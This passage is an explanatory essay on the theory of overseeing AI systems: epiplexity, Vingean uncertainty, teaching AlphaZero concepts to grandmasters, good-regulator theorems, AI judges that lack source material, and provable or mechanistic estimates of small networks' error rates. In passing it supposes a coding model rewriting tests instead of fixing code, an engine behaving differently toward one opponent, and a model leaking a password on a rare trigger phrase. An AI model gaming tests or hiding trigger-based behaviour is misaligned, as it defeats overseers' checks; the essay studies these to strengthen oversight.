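Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues instead estimate how many bits of structure a neural network has absorbed in training. The simplest way is to record the network's loss on each new piece of data before training on it, subtract the final loss, and add up the differences. For example, if the loss averages 9 bits per token (a word or part of a word) over the first thousand tokens, 6 bits over the next thousand, and 4 bits from then on, the estimate is $5 \times 1000 + 2 \times 1000 = 7000$ bits. The estimate is small for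 random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

This estimate is not a strict upper limit on the length of a program that meets the time limit. A more rigorous method, which usually takes two to ten times as long, trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to specify those data. The simple estimate is typically several times larger than the rigorous one, but the two mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

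Finzi and colleagues used the rigorous method to compare web text, online chess games and small images, with networks of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. Even in the text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

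These figures depend on the type of network, how well it has been tuned, the computing budget and the size of the dataset. Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula from how losses usually fall in large training runs. With constants that an earlier study fitted to language models, ten times as much computing raises the epiplexity by about 55% when computing is scarce, and doubling the dataset raises it by about 65% when computing is plentiful. Because the size of the dataset matters this much, it is unfortunate that they give the size of each sample in the comparison as five billion tokens in one place and one billion in another.

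Even the order of the data matters. In one experiment, some networks trained on chess games written with the moves first and the final position last, and others trained on the same games with the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse, and with enough computing, putting the position first gave both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that saw the position first were also better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

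Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity mainly to help choose training data. It could also apply to oversight, with an AI system's answers treated as the data and its inputs as given, but they did not test whether this use helps anyone supervise a system.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A club player facing a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, but she knows it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters smarter than their author.

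If the club player could predict all the engine's moves during a game, she could play those moves herself and would be as strong as the engine. Since she is weaker, she can't. The argument depends on her time being limited, because with the engine's code and enough time she could calculate every move by hand. She may still predict many moves, such as obvious recaptures. But even if she predicted nine moves out of ten, she could lose every game because of the moves she missed.

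To predict the result, she needs to know what counts as a win, that the engine chooses its moves in order to win, and that it is much better at this than she is. Chess ratings tell her how much better. If the engine's rating is $d$ points higher than hers, the standard formula gives it an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, where a draw counts as half a point. With a gap of 800 points, that is 0.99. For someone who only wants to bet on the game, the two ratings are an adequate description of both players.

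However, the ratings help predict the result only if you know the engine's goal. Suppose someone has secretly set the engine to lose as quickly as possible. Its moves might be just as hard to predict, but the club player would probably win. Or suppose the engine plays to win against everyone except one particular opponent. That opponent would then expect the wrong result based on the engine's record against everyone else.

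An overseer who cares how a system reaches its goal needs to know more than the goal itself. Suppose a company trains a coding model to make a program pass its tests. An overseer who knows that the model is very good at this can predict that the tests will pass. But she can't tell from the goal alone whether the model will fix the program or rewrite the tests.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

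A weaker player would have to learn something about how the stronger one chooses its moves to predict more than the result. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (Thomas McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

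They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These seemed likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. (They say that the stronger version's expected score would be 0.68, but the standard formula gives about 0.61.) In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights $v$, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

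$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the numbers inside the network after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ for the same numbers in a rejected one. They treated each $v$ as a possible concept, something that was more present in the continuations AlphaZero preferred. (The inequality needs some minimum margin in practice, or a list of zeros would satisfy it.)

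They kept fewer than 18 in every 1,000 of these candidates after two steps. First, they checked whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. A concept that passed the second step was unusual in the human games they sampled, but a grandmaster might still have known it.

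Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

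| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 52 | 13 | 24 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack a knight, which tempted the opponent to push a pawn and drive the bishop away. The bishop then retreated to the square where the grandmaster had moved it directly. But the pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, and in one continuation this allowed AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen four moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster had missed AlphaZero's idea in all four of the first puzzles on this concept, but found it in two of the four new ones.

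In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues conclude that machines can teach new concepts even to the best human players. The scores fit that conclusion but don't establish it. If the lessons had no effect and each grandmaster was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four improved. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied.

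The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves. Schut and colleagues did make a similar comparison with the AI student, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones. But training on a concept also improved the student's play in random positions. The grandmasters may likewise have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material for space, instead of the particular concepts.

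The lessons carried only a small part of AlphaZero's skill. After them, the grandmasters still chose a different move from AlphaZero's in 28 of the 52 puzzles. Schut and colleagues didn't test whether the grandmasters played better games, so the study can't show how much the concepts affected playing strength. The study also excluded any concept that the AI student couldn't learn or that the method couldn't express as a single list of weights.

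Much of AlphaZero's strength also comes from searching far more continuations than a person can, and Schut and colleagues accept that this computing power cannot be transferred. The grandmasters could often follow a continuation once they saw it, and research on AI debate relies on a similar difference between checking a computation and carrying it out. But in a new position, a grandmaster who remembers the bishop manoeuvre must still work out whether the queen sacrifice wins or loses.

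## Whether a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates

Unlike the grandmasters, who were trying to find AlphaZero's moves, an overseer usually has to keep what a system does within acceptable limits. She may be able to do that without predicting what it will do. In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, anything that keeps a system within limits is called a regulator, whether it is a thermostat or a lock-keeper. A well-known slogan in the field is that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. If this were true in a strong sense, a weak overseer could never regulate a much more complex AI system, because she lacks the capacity to model it.

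### Eight disturbances and two responses

The slogan grew out of an earlier result about how many different responses a regulator needs. Ashby called this result the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Suppose a cold store receives one load of warm goods a day. Each load would warm the store by a whole number of degrees, from 1 to 8, and all eight loads are equally likely. The manager has two possible responses. She can leave an extra cooler off, or switch it on and take 4 degrees off the temperature. The table shows how many degrees above its target the store ends up:

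| Warming from the load | Cooler off | Cooler on |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |

The law requires that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The table meets this condition because no number appears twice in the same column. With two columns, each outcome can appear at most twice. The manager gets one outcome from each of the eight rows, so whatever rule she follows, at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes remain. She can get down to four by switching the cooler on only for loads of 5 degrees or more, which always leaves the store 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too warm.

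The same argument works in bits. Let $D$ be the disturbance, $R$ the response and $E$ the outcome, and let $H$ be the entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record which one occurred. Under the condition, anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance, so $H(D) \le H(R) + H(E)$, or

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

Eight equally likely loads have an entropy of 3 bits, and a choice between two responses has at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of variation remain. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, also subtracts a constant from this minimum for buffering, such as thick insulation that reduces the variation before the manager does anything.

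Oversight is easier when the condition fails. If the manager could turn lorries away, that one response would keep the store at its target whichever of the eight loads arrived. An overseer who can switch off an AI system before it acts is in a similar position. She needs a variety of responses only because she also wants the system to do useful work.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough agreement between the goals of the parts. The paper includes speed and reach in its definition of variety. An overseer may have a dozen good responses to a cyberattack, but if she checks the system once a day and the attack takes an hour, she can't use any of them in time.

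### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, turned from the number of responses to what a regulator has to know. In their set-up, an event $s$ happens in the system, the regulator responds with $r$, and the two together determine the outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. The regulator may respond to the same event in different ways on different occasions. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, $H(Z)$, as small as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule

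$$h: S \to R$$

which gives one response for each event.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, for some event, an optimal regulator sometimes chose a response that led to outcome A and sometimes one that led to outcome B. It could then shift a little probability towards whichever outcome was already more common overall. This would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. For any given event, an optimal regulator can therefore mix only responses that lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always choosing one of them.

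Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only the rule $h$. In the cold store, the optimal rule depends only on whether a load would warm the store by more than 4 degrees. An optimal rule may even ignore the system completely. A manager who turns every lorry away is an optimal regulator, so "always refuse" counts as a model of the loads.

The title also claims too much with "every", because an optimal regulator that chooses at random among equivalent responses follows no such rule. Conant and Ashby dismiss these regulators as unnecessarily complex. After trying several mathematical definitions of "model", they also remark that one could apparently make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definition.

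A stronger result exists for some systems. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that Richens and others proved in 2025 that an agent able to pursue a wide range of goals with many steps must contain an approximate model of its surroundings. They interpret the 1970 theorem as showing only that an agent that minimises entropy acts deterministically.

A rule that gives lower entropy can give a worse result. The manager presumably wants the store close to its target, so she should switch the cooler on for any load of 3 degrees or more. This lowers the average distance from the target from 2.5 degrees to 1.75. But the possible outcomes now run from −1 to 4, and their entropy rises from 2 bits to 2.5, so this rule is worse by Conant and Ashby's measure. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the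 species of fish in a trawl.

The proof also assumes that the regulator can tell every event apart, since it sets the response to each event separately. Conant and Ashby knew that many regulators can't. A cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when its blood cools, but this response comes only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin also detect cold air directly, so the cow starts to warm up before its blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby argue that a regulator that senses only the effect of a disturbance can never be perfect, while one that senses the cause might be.

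### Models that an observer ascribes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. At each step, their regulator acts, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new internal state. An observer decides which combinations of regulator state and environment state count as good. The regulator is good if there is a non-empty set $Q$ of good combinations that the regulator and environment never leave once they are in it.

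The observer can then interpret each state $x$ of the regulator as a belief about the environment. The belief is that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in Q\,\}$$

Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 24, and the room drifts by at most one more degree after each switch. The room is therefore between 19 and 24 degrees while the heating is on, and between 20 and 25 while the heating is off. An observer can treat the thermostat as believing that the room is in whichever range applies, and these beliefs change as a careful person's might if she saw the same readings. Virgo and colleagues prove that a regulator is good exactly when an observer can ascribe beliefs to it that stay consistent in this way and always imply that the goal is met. Their proof covers deterministic systems that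 change in discrete steps, and they say that extending it to random ones is not straightforward.

The theorem applies to every good regulator because the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues compare a doorstop with a detective to show how much the models can differ. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can say it permanently believes that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop can hold it, while a detective's beliefs change with each clue. The researchers don't think the doorstop's model is worth taking seriously.

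Like a doorstop, a fifty-line filter that removes one forbidden command from a model's output works without representing how the model chooses its words. So an overseer's success in keeping an AI system within bounds is, by itself, poor evidence that she understands the system.

### Counting the bits that regulator and world share

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, looks for the model in the regulator itself. The world $W$ and the regulator $R$ are both programs, which interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a record $x$ of what the world did. The same world with the regulator off produces a record $y$. Ruffini counts the regulator as good if it makes the record simpler, which means that the gain

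$$\Delta = K(y) - K(x)$$

is positive. For example, the temperature log of a room with a thermostat usually compresses better than the log of a room that follows the weather.

The regulator contains a model, in Ruffini's sense, if it shares information with the world. The amount they share is

$$M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W, R)$$

which is the number of bits one saves by describing the two together instead of separately. Ruffini then gives every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length, and works out how probable any particular pair is once someone has seen the record $x$. The result is

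$$P((W,R) \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{M(W:R)} \cdot 2^{-\Delta}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. Each bit of gain halves the highest probability that a pair can have, and each shared bit doubles it. If the gain is 40 bits and the pair shares 10, its probability is at most $C \times 2^{-30}$, or about $C$ billionths.

In the proof, a pair's probability is roughly $2^{K(x)-K(W,R)}$, so a pair with a long joint description is improbable when the record is simple. The world can't be much simpler than $y$, because running it without the regulator prints $y$. A large gain therefore means that the world is complex although the record is simple. The pair can then have a short joint description only if the two programs share a lot of information.

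Ruffini concludes that a large gain makes low shared information exponentially unlikely. The bound is correct for each pair, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be an enormous number of pairs that share little. Suppose a machine plays a recording of a million coin tosses, but prints a million zeros instead if somebody holds down a switch. The regulator "hold down the switch" achieves a gain of about a million bits, but is too short to share more than a tiny amount of information with the recording. Each such machine is extremely improbable, as the bound requires. But there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible recordings, and the total probability of these machines doesn't shrink towards zero as the recordings get longer.

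Ruffini also makes a weaker claim, which is correct. Among explanations whose worlds are equally complex and whose regulators are equally complex, each extra bit that the world and regulator share doubles the explanation's odds. But this doesn't mean that a successful regulator must share much with its world, and in the example of the machine with the switch, it doesn't.

### How coarse a model can be

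A regulator still needs a description of the system that separates events calling for different responses. That description can be far coarser than the system. An overseer who can only allow an action, block it or ask a colleague needs to sort actions into at most three groups, however complex the AI system is. Naming a group takes at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits.

Kumar and colleagues apply the same condition to AI judges, which are language models that check the output of other models. An answer usually has to be consistent with some material, such as the article a system is summarising. If the answer would be acceptable with one version of that material but not another, the judge needs some way to tell the two versions apart.

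In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. That would have been a good answer if the passages had contained no cost information, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it caught the mistake.

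A theorem called the data-processing inequality puts a limit on judges like this. Let $V$ be the right verdict, $J$ everything the judge has to go on, and $Z$ its report. If the report depends on the right verdict only through $J$, then

$$I(V; Z) \le I(V; J)$$

where $I(A;B)$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits that $B$ reveals about $A$. In other words, processing can lose information about the right verdict but never add any. Suppose that the passages give a price half the time, and that the system replies with the same sentence whether they do or not. The sentence then carries no information about whether it is correct. A judge with nothing else to go on will be right half the time, no matter how clever it is or how long it thinks.

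A judge's background knowledge is part of $J$, though, and a judge that knows about building costs may suspect that some passage mentions them. The inequality also sets only an upper limit. A judge with a program's entire source code has all the information it needs to find a bug but may still miss it.

### What an AI judge has to see

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how much the missing material matters. They used seven public benchmarks and three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. They used all three judges on only two of the benchmarks. In the main comparisons, they kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied only the material it saw.

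On one of these, LLM-AggreFact, the judges had to decide whether source documents supported each of 1,100 claims. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

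Having the source didn't always help much. It raised Gemini's score from 0.614 to 0.639 on a benchmark of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. When Gemini checked translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors it found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower with the original text than without it. In these cases the judge had more information but made little use of it or used it badly.

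A judge may need only a small part of the source. In a test with 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini just the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Gemini found 90.8% of the errors that human annotators had marked, compared with 92.7% with the whole source. However, it still found 87.0% when it had everything except those sentences, which makes the result less impressive.

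The false complaints are more informative. Gemini made 3.36 per error-free answer with the full source and 3.73 with the 11%, and that difference was enough to make the short version miss the standard Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. Without the closest sentences, the number nearly tripled, so those sentences were the main reason the judge did not object to more correct statements. But somebody or something with access to the whole source had to select them, using the claims to find them. If an answer leaves out an important warning, it has no claim that would lead to the source sentence containing that warning.

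Extra material can also make a judge worse. On a set of news summaries, Gemini's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article alone to 0.618 when it also had a correct reference summary written by a person. Gemini could have ignored the reference summary, so the ceiling set by the data-processing inequality can't have dropped. Kumar and colleagues think Gemini treated true sentences as errors because the reference summary omitted them. On questions with a single right answer, adding the correct answer improved the score by about 0.05.

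### When a system acts on the judge's reports

A judge becomes a regulator when a system revises its work in response to the judge's reports. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a particular keyword. Two fairly small language models wrote 1,080 responses, with 1,664 requirements between them. Gemini reported faults, the models revised their own responses, and the program checked them again. Kumar and colleagues ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of requirements met or answers correct:

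| Feedback before the revision | IFEval | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original responses | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Judge with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| "Revise", with no report | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Error-free report from the checker | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the judge without the material saw the response but not the instruction. Its reports led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed and break 331 they had already met. The judge had wrongly listed some of those 331 as faults, and the models broke others while editing something else. On a smaller set of responses, the share of requirements met fell over three rounds from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%.

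Few developers would use a judge that never sees the task, so Kumar and colleagues also tested one that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if the developer had put these in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

But feedback from a badly informed judge can do less harm than an instruction to revise with no feedback. On the arithmetic problems, the instruction alone did far more damage than the judge's reports, perhaps because the model treated the instruction as evidence that its answer was wrong. On the factual questions, both gave about equally bad results.

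The tests also bear on requisite variety. A regulator needs enough different responses, but it also has to give the right ones. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, while a list of faults can carry many more. On 300 of the IFEval responses, a judge that saw the instruction improved the result by 3.6 percentage points with a score, 5.9 with a written report and only 1.3 with a list of the requirements it thought the response had failed. Its lists wrongly included about 60% of the requirements that the responses had met. The checker's own lists improved the result by 7.4 points, although fewer of them were distinct than of the judge's lists or written reports.

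The theory predicted less than Kumar and colleagues had expected. They wrote down 83 specific predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard they had set, though 50 went in the expected direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when the predictions were written. Most of the theory's numerical predictions failed, including all those that used an information measure to forecast which individual answers a judge would get wrong. The predictions that held were mostly simple comparisons between judges that saw the material and judges that didn't.

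## Proofs and estimates about small neural networks

An overseer who has a network's weights could run it on every possible input to see exactly how often it goes wrong, but any useful network has far too many possible inputs. Several researchers have tried to work out how often a network goes wrong with less computation, by reasoning from its weights. So far they have worked with networks thousands or millions of times smaller than a language model.

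In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had only one layer and 8,320 weights. On average, they answered 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs correctly. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy without trying every input.

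Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and prints a number. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. Because the argument is short and the same for every network, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A short proof therefore takes little computing time.

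### How structure shortens a proof

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention gives each part of the input a share, and the network averages the parts, weighted by their shares. In these networks, each number's share is about 3.4 times that of the number one below it. The network then copies what it attends to. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets a share of about 53%, so it also gets the highest score and becomes the answer. The copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, which are hardly ever the largest of four.

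This structure reduces the number of cases to check. Suppose the input is 12, 50, 31, 7. Because the network takes an average, the 12 and the 31 together can't push it further toward a wrong answer than the worse of them would if it appeared twice. So if the network is right about 12, 50, 12, 7 and about 31, 50, 31, 7, and about a few similar inputs, it must be right about this one too. The program only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, and there are at most $64^3$, or 262,144, of these. It also calculates the tables that describe attention and copying only once, which takes much less work than running the whole network for each case.

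An even shorter proof considers only two numbers at a time. For example, the last number in the input has a small direct effect on the scores, separate from attention. The program assumes the most harmful effect that any last number could have, instead of working out the effect for every combination. This weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the effect is around 2.5 points, while a number that gets all the attention typically scores about 22 points higher than the others.

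| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and still guarantees 95% accuracy. (The figure of $2^{47}$ operations for the first proof looks too high. A network of this size needs roughly 66,000 operations per input, or about $2^{40}$ in all, but even then the second proof would be more than 30,000 times shorter.) Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. Even the 95.3% guarantee allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, while the networks gave about 13,000 on average.

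The saving in computation grows quickly with input size. For networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, more than any computer could perform. The proof that considers three numbers at a time took under two minutes and still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

The last column of the table gives what Gross and colleagues call the proof's unexplained dimensionality, a measure of how much of the network the proof leaves unexplained. It is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the network has the structure used in the proof. Checking every input assumes no structure, so it requires a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the $64^4$ inputs, or $64^5 = 2^{30}$ numbers. The second proof needs only the entries in five tables, about 12,800 numbers.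 A shorter description is possible, because the network's 8,320 weights determine all five tables.

Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained were generally shorter. Gross and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that understanding a network helps to shorten proofs about it. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the assumed structure more closely.

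### Small errors with no pattern

In these networks, larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is. This pattern accounts for almost all of the attention table and is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so replacing the whole table with it causes only a small error.

However, the table is the product of several smaller tables, and multiplying them takes time. Gross and colleagues tried to save that time by simplifying each smaller table separately. The error in each was small, but they had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

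Suppose a calculation contains 1,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.3. But a proof that uses only the size of the errors must allow for all of them having the same sign, so its limit on the total is 10, which is about 30 times too high. If this happens at three successive steps and the overestimates multiply, the final limit is about 30,000 times too high.

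A better proof would need a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand, just as there is usually no short description of the results of a million coin tosses. Doing the multiplication in full would show that the errors are small, but the proof was supposed to avoid that work. They suggest aiming for guarantees about what typically happens instead of the worst case.

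### Explanations that only an algorithm reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, has since dropped the requirement that people understand the explanation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation can be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm will read it. Suzuki and Wang's theorem on short explanations is therefore no longer an obstacle, but computing time still is.

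The algorithm is meant to estimate an average, such as the fraction of a model's outputs that would be catastrophic. ARC hopes developers could train a model to reduce that fraction. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs, but this fails if they are very rare.

Suppose a model leaks a password only when three things happen in the same conversation, and each happens in one conversation in 1,000. If they are independent, the model leaks the password in one conversation in a billion. An overseer who waited for leaks would need about a billion conversations to expect one. But in 100,000 conversations she would expect to see each of the three things about 100 times. That would typically let her estimate each rate to within about 10%, and the rate of leaks to within about 17%.

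Her estimate, however, depends on the three things being independent. Suppose a phrase that appears in one conversation in a million sets off all three. The true rate of leaks is then about 1,000 times her estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of her 100,000 conversations includes the phrase. To rule this out, she would need to know from the model's structure that no such phrase exists.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from a network's structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC has not yet defined the term formally, but its illustrations make the idea fairly clear. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with $n$-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Treating these inputs as a sample would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$, because the analysis so far gives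 no reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

Mechanistic estimates can also be crude. Suppose three switches are each independently on half the time, and a lamp lights only if switches 1 and 2 are both on and switches 2 and 3 are both on. Each pair is on a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because switch 2 belongs to both pairs. An explanation that accounted for the shared switch would correct the estimate.

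Unlike a proof, an estimate of this kind can be wrong, but it doesn't require assuming the worst about every detail. For example, treating the signs of the 1,000 small errors as unrelated would give an estimated total of about 0.3 instead of the worst case of 10.

### The matching sampling principle

If someone estimates a network's average output by running it on $N$ random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by $N$. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well in about the same computing time, given a suitable explanation whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the network's. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

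An explanation could satisfy the first version of this principle by simply stating the answer. ARC therefore divides the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. There are usually far too many contexts for an explanation to list all the answers. In this version, the estimate $G(c)$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(c) - \mu(c))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M(c,x)\big]$$

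where $M(c,x)$ is the network's output, $\mu(c)$ is its true average in the context $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ is an average over contexts.

To see why this might be possible, suppose that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, but a simple analysis gives an estimate of 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 random inputs. But perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to list those ten bits, and the estimator can use its computing time to try all 1,024 combinations.

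If a network has no such structure, a mechanistic estimate may do little better than sampling. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained ones, because training gives them a lot of structure.

The principle only requires a good explanation to exist, so ARC also proposes a stronger version, in which an algorithm observes the training and builds the explanation alongside the network. This would take about as much computing time as the training itself, roughly doubling the cost, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

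### Which networks ARC has explained

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC published it as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks completely. ARC judges its own explanations partly by comparing their accuracy and compute use with those of sampling, and partly by a method called surprise accounting.

Surprise accounting measures coincidences in bits. A result that had one chance in 1,024 of occurring by accident counts as 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. ARC adds up the surprise in everything the explanation had to check, plus any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that went into the network. For example, if a developer made 1,024 random networks and kept the best one, that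 would be 10 bits of selection, so a 10-bit coincidence would need no further explanation.

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Fully understood? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

With two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, the smallest network's answer depends on whether $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ is positive or negative. Both coefficients are positive, and their values differ among six regions of the input plane. In four of these regions, the answer is right even though the coefficients differ from each other. In the other two, which contain the pairs of equal numbers, the coefficients match to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. The geometry gives an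 error rate of about one in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

To reach this conclusion, ARC checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, which it counts as 14 bits of surprise. It counts another 4 bits for checking which coefficient was larger in four of the regions, and 22 for the two close matches, for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks it plausible that this equals the amount of selection in training, but has not measured that amount.

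Checking regions one by one doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

In the network with 432 parameters, ARC worked out approximately what five of the 16 neurons compute. They compute the largest number so far, or the largest with one particular number left out. This is useful because the second-largest number in a list becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% of answers right.

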